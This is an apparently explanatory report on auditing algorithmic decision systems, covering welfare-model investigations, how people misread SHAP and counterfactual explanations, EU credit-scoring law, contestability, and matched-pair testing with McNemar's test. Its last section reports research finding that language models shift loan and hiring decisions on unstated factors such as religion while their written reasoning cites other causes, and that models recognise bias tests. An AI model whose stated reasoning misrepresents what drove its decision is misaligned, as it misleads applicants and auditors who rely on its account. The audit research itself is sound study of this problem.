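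Combinations of inputs were a bigger problem, because 315 inputs make 49,455 pairs and more than 5 million sets of three. Even if a computer scored them all, someone would have to decide which results mattered and which described people who couldn't exist. The reporters used interviews with welfare recipients to choose realistic profiles. They found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

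They then repeated the tests on artificial data and with other cutoffs, and asked academics to review the method before and after the experiment. All this work applied to one version of the model. Rotterdam retrained it every year, and only 70% of the inputs were the same in 2020–21 as in 2017–18, so the results might not hold for people whom earlier versions scored.

### Amsterdam and Kenya

Two later investigations in Lighthouse Reports' *Methodologies Archive*, from June 2025 and May 2026, help to separate the causes of delay.

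Amsterdam built a welfare model with only 15 inputs, of a type designed to be easy to interpret, and complied immediately with a request for documents and code. Lighthouse Reports still spent eight months on tests. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual outcomes, so the reporters designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. The reporters call this arrangement time-consuming. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

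The model's behaviour also changed during development. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city adjusted the training data, which removed much of the difference. In a live pilot, however, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. Anyone who analysed only the first version would have reported the opposite of what the pilot showed.

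Kenya sets health insurance premiums using a linear regression that predicts household income from 43 inputs, such as the material of the roof. Anyone with the weights could read off the effect of each answer, but the model was secret. Lighthouse Reports recounts that its partner Africa Uncensored asked the health authority for the formula, inputs and weights in August 2025. The authority didn't acknowledge the request until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond, and in November it released everything except the weights.

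The reporters then estimated the weights from a government survey of 17,000 households. A computer can fit such a model in moments, but the investigation lasted more than ten months. The reporters also obtained a consultants' report that recommended a different design, so they had to build and test a second version. The first version put 54% of low-income households in the correct income band, and the second put 47%. Neither is certain to match the model used in Kenya.

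Some requests for information get no useful answer. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that many American agencies never answered a non-profit's questions about a fraud-detection product called Fraudcaster, and others withheld test results as proprietary. Ten years after Michigan launched an automated system that wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people, a lawyer who represented some of them still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

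### What faster computers would change

A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 121-day calculation to about three hours. But adding ten inputs would cancel that gain, because each input doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A faster computer also makes no difference if the investigator has to query the model through a lender's website that accepts only ten queries a second.

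Access to the model file can reduce the computing problem more than better hardware does. Someone who could only submit cases to Rotterdam's model would need to evaluate a 95-digit number of coalitions to compute exact Shapley values for its 315 inputs. With the model file, a tree algorithm could compute these values quickly for the sum of the trees' outputs, before the model scales it into a risk score.

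The Rotterdam reporters had to wait for an appeal hearing and work out which inputs had to change together, and the city had three weeks to reply. Faster hardware would have saved them very little time. Feathers counts six years from the model's introduction to the public's first full picture of how it worked, by which time Rotterdam had already stopped using it.

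## Why non-specialists find the results hard to read and use

The Rotterdam reporters understood their own tests and had academics check them. A person refused a loan usually gets a chart or a sentence of explanation, with nobody to interpret it. In studies, such readers can generally read a chart correctly but then draw further conclusions that it doesn't support, mostly without noticing. Even a reader who makes no mistakes may find little in the explanation that helps her challenge the decision.

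### What people read into an explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had no formal training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card. They showed each person the case of "Alex", who had asked for a higher credit limit and received a score of 31 from a small neural network with six inputs. The participants saw three explanations of that score, one at a time: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual explanation, and ICE curves, which show how Alex's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed fixed. For each one, they answered four questions using that explanation alone:

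- Which three inputs had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a given input raise the score or lower it?
- Would the score go up or down if that input increased?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

No single type of explanation contains the answers to all four questions. Attributions cover the first two, ICE curves cover the last two, and a counterfactual explanation covers only the last. Participants usually answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely said so. Instead, they guessed how the explanation worked and based their answer on that guess.

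| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | An input's sign and size show what would happen if it increased | 4 |
| Attributions | The signs show which way to change the inputs | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The inputs it names mattered most to the score | 7 |
| Counterfactual | An input that has to increase must have lowered the score | 4 |
| ICE curves | The steepest curve belongs to the most important input | 9 |
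| ICE curves | The curve's height at the current value shows the input's contribution | 6 |
| ICE curves | The same curves hold for other applicants | 9 |

These conclusions would be wrong for the lender's model. One participant reasoned that three of Alex's inputs had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and he needed to increase them. The refused applicant's high debt has an attribution of −20 when she is compared with the approved applicant who scores 80, so by the same reasoning she should borrow more. The size of the attribution is also misleading, because paying off the debt would raise her score by only 10 points.

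Her counterfactual explanation is "With high income, you would have been approved." A reader who thinks like seven of the nine participants will conclude that income mattered most to her score. But the change that would get her the loan need not explain why her score differs from another applicant's. Compared with an applicant who has low income and low debt, and who scores 30, her debt accounts for all of the 10-point gap and her income for none of it.

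The steepness of ICE curves misled all nine participants. Suppose an applicant with high income and high debt scores 50. She would score 20 if her income were low and 80 if her debt were low, so both of her curves cover 30 points and look equally steep. But compared with an applicant who has high income and low debt, and so scores 80, her debt has an attribution of −30 and her income has an attribution of zero, because both applicants have high income.

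All nine also assumed that they could predict the result of several changes by adding up the gains from separate curves. Xuan and colleagues count "what could Alex change?" as a question that ICE curves can answer, which is right for a single change. With two changes, an interaction can make the sum wrong. The refused applicant's curves show a gain of 30 points for high income and 10 for low debt. Adding these to her score of 20 gives 60, but she would score 80 if she made both changes.

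Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after the "leaky abstractions" of software engineering, which are simplifications that people can use safely only if they know some of the details they hide. Here the hidden details are how the method produced the numbers. People can read what an attribution chart shows without knowing these details, but they need them to see that the chart doesn't show what to change.

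### Why extra explanations did not correct the mistakes

Participants still had trouble when they saw all three explanations together, even though the answers to all four questions were then on the screen, so missing information was not the only cause. They tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, noticed that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that curves show importance. Another said the increases and decreases in the attribution chart made no sense, and relied on the curves alone.

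The refused applicant could easily make the first of these mistakes, because her curves and her attributions against the applicant who scores 80 both rank income first. The case of the applicant who scores 50 shows that the two methods measure different things, but nothing in the refused applicant's own case does.

The interviewers then offered a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation. This made the right information easier to find, but participants often still misread the explanations. One read about attributions and still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual explanation were the important ones. Another was confused that the importance ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex, and the chatbot did not make clear why the local ranking couldn't replace the global one.

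Research on learning has found that people often keep a misconception after they receive correct information, unless someone also points out what was wrong with the old belief. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question and, if not, explains why before showing one that can. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary software calculates the explanations, which reduces the risk of invented numbers.

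### How often people get it wrong

Xuan and colleagues tested the new chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. Each person studied either attributions or ICE curves for two sample applicants and then answered ten questions about two others. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option for every question.

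The researchers assigned people at random to three groups. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second also used a limited chatbot that explained what the chart couldn't show but offered no alternative. The third used the full chatbot. Nobody had a chatbot during the test.

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
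| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions, "cannot tell" questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Attributions, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Someone who ignored the chart and chose "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, better than either group that received only an explanation. Those groups did worst on the questions that couldn't be answered from the explanation. Participants given only ICE curves recognised only about one in six of these questions as unanswerable.

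The totals for attributions don't quite match the figures above them. Four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7% average 44.3%, but the reported total is 49.3%. The same calculation gives 71.6% for the full chatbot, which is reported as 76.0%. The gain is about 27 percentage points either way.

With the full chatbot, scores on the answerable questions rose by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation. Choosing "cannot tell" more often would have lowered those scores, so that habit alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, people still missed about a third of the "cannot tell" questions for attributions and about two-fifths for ICE curves.

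Part of the gain may come from practice. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant, and those with the full chatbot used it for an average of 7.4 minutes. They spent 16.2 minutes on the whole study, compared with 10.1 for people who had only the explanation. No group spent the extra six minutes studying the chart alone or reading a plain list of its limits, so it's unclear how much of the improvement required a chatbot. The researchers had also given the chatbot a list of common misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of information. The test therefore measured whether people had learned those particular limits, within minutes of being taught them.

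The study covered one credit model and two types of explanation, but the need it identifies seems real. A language model counted 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots as going beyond the explanation in front of them, though the researchers treat this count as exploratory.

### Feeling that one understands

The chatbots had much less effect on how well people felt they understood. Ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the groups' test scores differed by up to 32 points. People who used the limited chatbot with attributions answered more questions correctly than people who had no chatbot, but rated the explanation as less detailed, probably because they had become more aware of what it left out. A lender that chose between explanations based on customer satisfaction could therefore pick the one that leaves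 customers worse informed.

Many evaluations measure only whether people feel they understand. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) added written text to SHAP charts for a model that predicts liver disease. Five lay people and two doctors rated three versions from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I feel confident that I understood the model's reasoning". The lay people's average rating was 1.55 for the chart alone, 2.64 with text from ChatGPT, and 3.28 when the software also gave ChatGPT background such as the meaning of each input. The doctors' ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 3.9 and then 4.2, and the doctors wanted shorter text.

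The lay people's confidence rose from 1.6 to 3.8, more than any of their other ratings, but nobody tested whether they had understood correctly, and ChatGPT's text gives some reason for doubt. In one example, ChatGPT took a small negative attribution for a liver enzyme as a sign that the patient's level might be in a safer range. The attribution shows only that the level lowered the model's estimate relative to the reference, and the model could be wrong about what that level means for the patient. Dwiyanti and colleagues also found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the individual's prediction, so they added definitions to their instructions to prevent this. For the refused applicant, that confusion would mean mistaking the average score of 45 for her own score of 20.

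In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both how well people felt they understood explanations of image classifiers and how well they actually did. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group talked to a chatbot trained for the purpose, another talked to the standard model it was based on, and the third read written material. The researchers tested everyone before and after, and report that the specially trained chatbot improved comprehension the most. Accuracy remains a concern with any such system. To remove false statements from the training conversations, the researchers used a detector that classified only 79.5% of test sentences correctly.

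People trained in machine learning can also misread the results. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and coauthors, which found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, and work by Collaris and coauthors, which found that practitioners' expectations of attributions did not consistently match the methods' assumptions. Specialists can at least look up how a tool produced its numbers, but a loan applicant with only a printed chart cannot.

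### What EU law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Article 22 allows such decisions in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them, but the person can ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals, so lawyers have long argued about whether the right exists and what it covers.

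The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts that an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Another court had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The case before the EU court concerned the enforcement of that order.

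The central passage of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, entitles the customer to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to produce the result. The company must give this explanation in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The court's press release adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. If the company believes the information includes a trade secret, it can't simply withhold it. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must inform an authority or court, which then balances both sides' interests.

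Lenders can't easily avoid these duties by buying scores from someone else. In an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, described in Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

Some common methods may not meet the "actually applied" wording. A surrogate describes an imitation of the model, so a customer could reasonably object that this isn't the procedure the company applied to her data. The requirement that she be able to understand the explanation is just as demanding, given how people in Xuan and colleagues' study fared with standard charts.

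Legal experts also found explanations hard to understand and lacking in information in *The explanation dialogues*, a study by State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025). The researchers showed them several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP attributions and contrastive explanations, which point to similar cases with a different outcome. They collected nine questionnaires and conducted six interviews, and could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The researchers did not examine the separate right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions based on the output of systems the Act classes as high-risk.

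### What an explanation can prove about a decision

An applicant who is refused a loan can accept the decision and try to do better next time, or she can argue that it was wrong. Researchers call the first option recourse and the second contestation. The explanation "With high income, you would have been approved" helps with recourse if she can raise her income. It doesn't help her contest the refusal, because it gives no reason to think the lender should have approved her with the income she has.

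*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a lending decision can be wrong by the lender's own standards. Suppose a lender wants to lend to anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, and refuses an applicant. If 20% of people with her inputs would repay, the refusal is correct given what the lender knows. But if she is one of the 20%, it is still a mistake about her, because the lender's aim was to lend to people who repay. The refusal would be wrong in the other sense if people with her inputs had a 60% chance of repaying and the model underestimated it.

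Supporters of explanations hope that people will spot errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds of conflict between the two and argue that, even when the common-sense rule is right, a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near the person's case.

- **Similar people should get the same decision.** Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that a lender refused someone who earns $39,900 but would have approved her at $40,000. If two such similar people deserve the same answer, one of these decisions is wrong. But the wrong one may be the approval at $40,000.
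- **Some inputs should only count one way.** Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's score. If that makes no sense, the model's estimates are off somewhere nearby. The error may be too small to change anybody's decision, or may affect only people who ask for much larger loans.
- **Some facts should settle the matter.** Suppose an applicant thinks that a high salary is reason enough to approve a loan, while Anchors finds a rule under which the model nearly always refuses people like her. If enough people nearby meet both conditions, the model must be wrong about some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues show that this doesn't establish which ones.

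The common-sense rules also have exceptions. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement, and heavy debts may outweigh a high salary. Most models make some errors, so showing that a model makes them, without showing where, is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues aim to find evidence that should persuade a lender, on the lender's own terms, to reverse a decision, and the argument seems sound for that purpose. They propose three kinds of evidence that could do this.

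**Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers used to start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. If she ought to be refused, 40 of the models are wrong about her, and if she ought to be approved, 60 are. So a model trained in this way has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

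chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

This is a stronger reason to review the decision than to reverse it, because most of the models still refuse her. Even if all 100 models refused her and the formula gave a minimum of zero, they could all be wrong in the same way. The calculation also assumes that her data are correct, and it requires access to the training data.

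**Incorrect data.** If the lender recorded the refused applicant's income as low when it was high, her correct score is 50 and she should have the loan. The lender could dispute this only by questioning its own model. If the lender had instead recorded her debt as high when it was low, correcting the error would raise her score from 20 to 30, and she would still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data held about them and try a limited number of alternative values in the model.

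People affected by a decision may have evidence that the model didn't consider. A student whom software flags for cheating, for example, can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a file's version history. The flag may be justified given only the exam answers and still be wrong about the student. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available information, adding more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But when a loan applicant offers new evidence, the lender probably has no model that accepts it, so the applicant has to argue for its importance and negotiate.

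Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation of the GDPR, that people in the EU may already have rights to all three. For example, they connect the right to express a point of view with submitting new evidence. They acknowledge that honoring these rights would be costly for lenders, who would have to train extra models and answer every submission.

### When a counterfactual is enough

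Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more optimistic about one use of counterfactual explanations. Their example is "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." If that is true of a hiring model with everything else about the candidate unchanged, the candidate has grounds to demand a review. It doesn't matter whether the candidate was the best person for the job, or whether the model treats the candidate's racial group fairly on average.

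The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and ask only whether a decision was accurate by the lender's standards. They also look for evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, while Huang and Grote require only enough to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review. A counterfactual explanation can be enough to justify a review but not to reverse the decision.

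Sometimes the counterfactual has to be combined with other facts. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose case led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. To make his case, he would need the counterfactual "With a better result on the personality test, you would have been offered an interview", but he would also have to show that his illness caused the poor result and had little bearing on how well he could do the job. Reports from his previous jobs could help with the second point, but another applicant with the same test result might have none.

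In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation helps him see which assumption to challenge, but it is his diagnosis that undermines the prediction, and a diagnosis like this is the third kind of evidence on Freiesleben and colleagues' list.

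Huang and Grote agree that counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. In their hypothetical example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would discover the mistake only if her explanation happened to mention that ratio, whereas showing her the records would always reveal it.

The same difficulty affects discrimination cases, because many counterfactuals are usually true at once and the decision-maker chooses which to disclose. A company could truthfully tell a rejected candidate that one more year of experience would have got him the job, without mentioning that being white would also have got him the job. Methods that search for the smallest change might not find the second answer. Methods designed for recourse would exclude it, because they search for changes a person can make.

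Checking characteristics one at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Race and sex interact here, as income and debt do in the lender's formula, and only changing both reveals the effect. Testing every combination takes three checks for two yes-or-no characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Even if no check changes the decision, the model could still be discriminating through a proxy such as a postcode.

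Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model their own questions. Behm could have asked about his test result and then about his race, without relying on the company to choose the relevant explanation. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Since many applicants wouldn't know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest providing case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge.

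This would remove much of the appeal of counterfactual explanations, which companies like partly because they are cheap to produce and easy to read. It might also help people game the model, especially those who are already well off. Huang and Grote acknowledge these drawbacks but don't say at what point they would become too great. They also leave open whether someone who can ask only a few questions should start by testing her strongest suspicion or spread the questions across different kinds of input.

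## Designing a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test starts from a suspicion about one factor. If the consumer group suspects that a lender prefers long-term residents, it can submit pairs of applications that differ only in length of residence and compare the decisions. The group chooses the factor and decides what result would confirm its suspicion before submitting the applications. This differs from a counterfactual explanation, where a search run after the decision identifies the input.

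### From job applications to software

Social scientists tested employers this way long before anyone tested models. In some American studies, researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that two people never match in everything an employer might notice, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may behave differently. They also note that actors are expensive, so researchers use few pairs, and one badly matched pair can drive the result.

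In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, usually four per advertisement, and randomly gave each one a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African American-sounding names about one for every 15. Among résumés with White-sounding names, the better ones received nearly 30% more callbacks, but quality made less difference among those with African American-sounding names. The researchers found this interaction between name and quality only because they varied both.

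Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages across different résumés because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. A model that judges each case separately can't detect the repetition, so an investigator can submit both versions of one case as a matched pair. Differences between applicants then don't affect the comparison.

### The procedure

1. State the factor, the two values to compare and the expected effect.
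2. Build matched pairs from realistic cases.
3. Check that nothing except the factor differs within a pair.
4. Fix the number of pairs and the analysis before seeing any results.
5. Run the queries.
6. Report the size of the effect with its uncertainty, whatever it turns out to be.

A usable statement for the first step would be "The lender approves newcomers less often than otherwise identical long-term residents, by at least 2 percentage points." The statement needs a minimum because a sample can only show that an average effect is probably smaller than some figure, not that it is exactly zero. The group therefore has to decide which effects are too small to care about.

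Some cases should lie near the model's cutoff. A set of only excellent and hopeless applicants would make almost any factor look irrelevant, because no single change could reverse the decision. If the model returns a score, the group should also compare scores, which can reveal an effect too small to change the decision.

Building a pair from a form means changing one box, but in text the editor has to find every trace of the factor. The instructions in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) for changing a person's gender cover pronouns, gendered nouns, honorifics, first names, and names inside e-mail addresses. Sometimes one phrase states two traits. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of "a gay man", which should become "a gay woman" in a test of gender and "a straight man" in a test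 of sexual orientation.

People should then check at least a sample of the pairs. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged whether machine-made edits to scientific papers had the intended effect, were plausible and changed as little as possible. They disagreed on 40% of the edits to papers' conclusions, partly because it was unclear how inserting a word like "significant" affected a claim. A test can't show what the model responded to if careful readers disagree about what the edit changed.

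Fixing the analysis in advance guards against the common mistake of stopping a test as soon as its results look significant. Suppose a factor has no effect, and researchers check the results ten times as they come in, planning to stop once they reach significance at the usual 5% level. Their risk of a false alarm is then about 19%, not 5%.

The queries should include controls. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, changes a patient's gender and first name together and keeps the symptoms, vital signs and medical history the same. As a control, it also changes only the name, for instance from Keisha to Aaliyah, which keeps gender and race the same. If that swap changes as many decisions as the main one, gender probably isn't the reason. A second control is to plant an effect of known size in the data and check whether the analysis recovers it.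 Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted gaps in the rankings of emergency patients. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

### Testing several factors together

The first lender's model has three inputs with two values each, so the group can test every combination with eight queries. Statisticians call this a full factorial design.

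| Income | Debt | Score as newcomer | Score as long-term resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 20 | 20 |
| Low | Low | 30 | 30 |
| High | High | 50 | 50 |
| High | Low | 80 | 80 |

Each input's effect is the difference between two averages of four scores. The effects are 40 points for income, 20 for debt and none for residence, which match the partial dependence figures. Residence makes no difference in any of the four rows, so its zero isn't the result of opposite effects cancelling out. Low debt adds more points when income is high than when it is low, which shows the interaction.

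The design saves queries because each score is used in three comparisons. The eight cases contain 12 matched pairs, four for each input, and running each pair separately would take 24 queries instead of eight. But the number of cases doubles with each extra input, as the number of coalitions does for Shapley values, so 20 inputs would take about 29 hours at ten queries a second. If the cases are written applications, the group also has to repeat every combination for many different applicants.

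A fractional design uses a carefully chosen part of the full set. Here is half of it:

| Income | Debt | Residence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Long-term | 20 |
| Low | Low | Newcomer | 30 |
| High | High | Newcomer | 50 |
| High | Low | Long-term | 80 |

Each value of each input appears twice, once with each value of every other input. The estimates for income (65 − 25 = 40) and debt (55 − 35 = 20) are still correct. But long-term residents average 50 and newcomers 40, so long-term residence appears to add 10 points.

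That false effect comes from the interaction between income and debt. In these four cases, the long-term residents are the applicants whose income and debt are both favourable or both unfavourable, so no calculation can separate the effect of that pattern from the effect of residence. The other four cases would give −10 for residence, and all eight together give the correct value, zero.

The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs. For 20 yes-or-no inputs, a standard fractional design needs only 32 of the 1,048,576 combinations to estimate every input's average effect, provided that the inputs don't interact. Adding 32 mirror-image cases, in which every input takes its opposite value, prevents an interaction between two inputs from appearing as the effect of a third, but interactions among three inputs can still distort the estimates. A sensible plan is to use a fractional design to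 find the few inputs that seem to matter and then run a full factorial on those, which takes only 32 combinations for five inputs.

Vohra and Ravikiran used a related design to test whether language models rank job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients differently by race. When they showed models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. In open-ended answers, the models described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests. But the models also ranked the candidates equal when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical content.

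Vohra and Ravikiran varied both race and quality among the four applications in each list, following a pattern called a Graeco-Latin square. Across the lists, each race appears equally often at every level of quality and in every position. The smallest such pattern has four lists and uses 16 of the 64 possible combinations of race, quality and position. This allows a fair comparison between races even though no list contains two identical applications. With this design, they also found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least about as large as any effect of race they measured.

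### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose the group now tests a lender that has a language model read written applications. It submits 1,000 matched pairs that differ only in length of residence:

| | Newcomer approved | Newcomer refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-term resident approved** | 520 | 40 |
| **Long-term resident refused** | 20 | 420 |

The lender approves 560 of the long-term residents and 540 of the newcomers, a difference of 2 percentage points. Both versions get the same decision in 940 pairs, so all the evidence about a difference is in the other 60.

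McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, compares the two kinds of flip. If residence made no difference on balance, each flip would be as likely to favour the newcomer as the long-term resident, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that 60 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 about once in 100 attempts. With fewer than about 25 flips, the formula becomes unreliable, so the group should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

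The p-value doesn't show how large the effect is, so the group should also report a confidence interval. The 95% interval for matched pairs is:

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000

This gives a range of 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Someone who treated the two versions as separate groups of 1,000 people would get −2.4 to 6.4 and wrongly conclude that the data showed no effect. Pairing makes the estimate much more precise because it removes the variation between applicants.

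Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely. If the group tested 20 irrelevant factors, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The residence result, at about 0.01, fails this threshold. That result is fairly good evidence if residence was the only factor the group planned to test, but if it was the most striking of 20, the group should repeat the test with new pairs before accusing anyone.

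McNemar's test can miss a factor whose effects cancel out. If 30 decisions flipped in each direction, the result would be zero, even though residence might have changed all 60. If a model always gives the same answer to the same case, a single flip in a properly matched pair proves that the factor changed that decision. A language model's answers can vary by chance, so the group should also submit pairs of identical applications. If about 6% of those flip as well, chance variation is enough to explain the 60 flips.

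### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect worth finding, the share of pairs expected to flip, and the strictness of the threshold:

number of pairs ≈ k × (share of pairs that flip) / (effect)²

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, k is 7.85 at a significance threshold of 0.05 and 14.9 at a threshold of 0.0025. If the group expects 6% of decisions to flip and wants to detect an effect of 2 percentage points, it needs about 1,200 pairs to test one factor, or about 2,200 pairs per factor to test 20. Detecting an effect of 1 percentage point would take four times as many. A small pilot study can estimate the share of decisions that flip.

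If the group rounds up to 2,500 pairs per factor, each factor takes 5,000 queries. At ten queries a second, one factor takes a little over eight minutes and 20 factors take less than three hours. The number of inputs the model receives doesn't affect this total, because the group runs queries only for the factors it tests. Writing and checking the pairs will usually take much longer than running them.

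### Testing hundreds of factors automatically

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated most of this work. They presented the study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They were looking for factors that change a language model's decisions but that the model seldom mentions in its written reasoning, and they call any such systematic shift a "bias", whether or not it is unfair. They tested seven models on hiring (1,336 résumés), loan approval (2,500 invented applications) and university admissions (1,500 invented applications). The procedure works as follows:

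1. Software groups similar applications together, and a language model reads 30 of them and suggests factors that might matter. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. A second language model writes two versions of each application for each factor, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite.
3. A third model rates up to 100 pairs per factor from 1 to 5 for how well they isolate it. A factor stays in only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
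4. The software drops any factor that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
5. Testing starts with about 200 pairs per factor, and the number doubles at each stage. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, decides which effects are significant.
6. A factor counts as a finding if its effect is significant and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped.

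Testing of a factor stops early if the evidence for it is overwhelming, in which case it passes, or if it has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance, in which case it is dropped. The threshold for passing is very strict at first and relaxes as pairs accumulate, so that repeated checking doesn't produce extra false alarms. These rules cut the total cost by about a third.

The procedure produced 52 findings, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Some examples, with the intervals the researchers published:

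| Model and task | Version favoured | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| QwQ-32B, admissions | Female applicant | 6.0 | 2.3 to 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Fluent English | 4.8 | 1.8 to 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 0.4 to 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1, loans | Female applicant | 1.7 | −0.9 to 4.2 |

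Every gender finding favoured women, and every finding on race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The software often tested the same trait in several ways, for example by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another, so the 52 findings represent fewer than 52 separate drivers.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said they belonged to a minority religion (p < 0.000001). The model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped between versions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by other strengths in the other, so someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that debt drove the decision.

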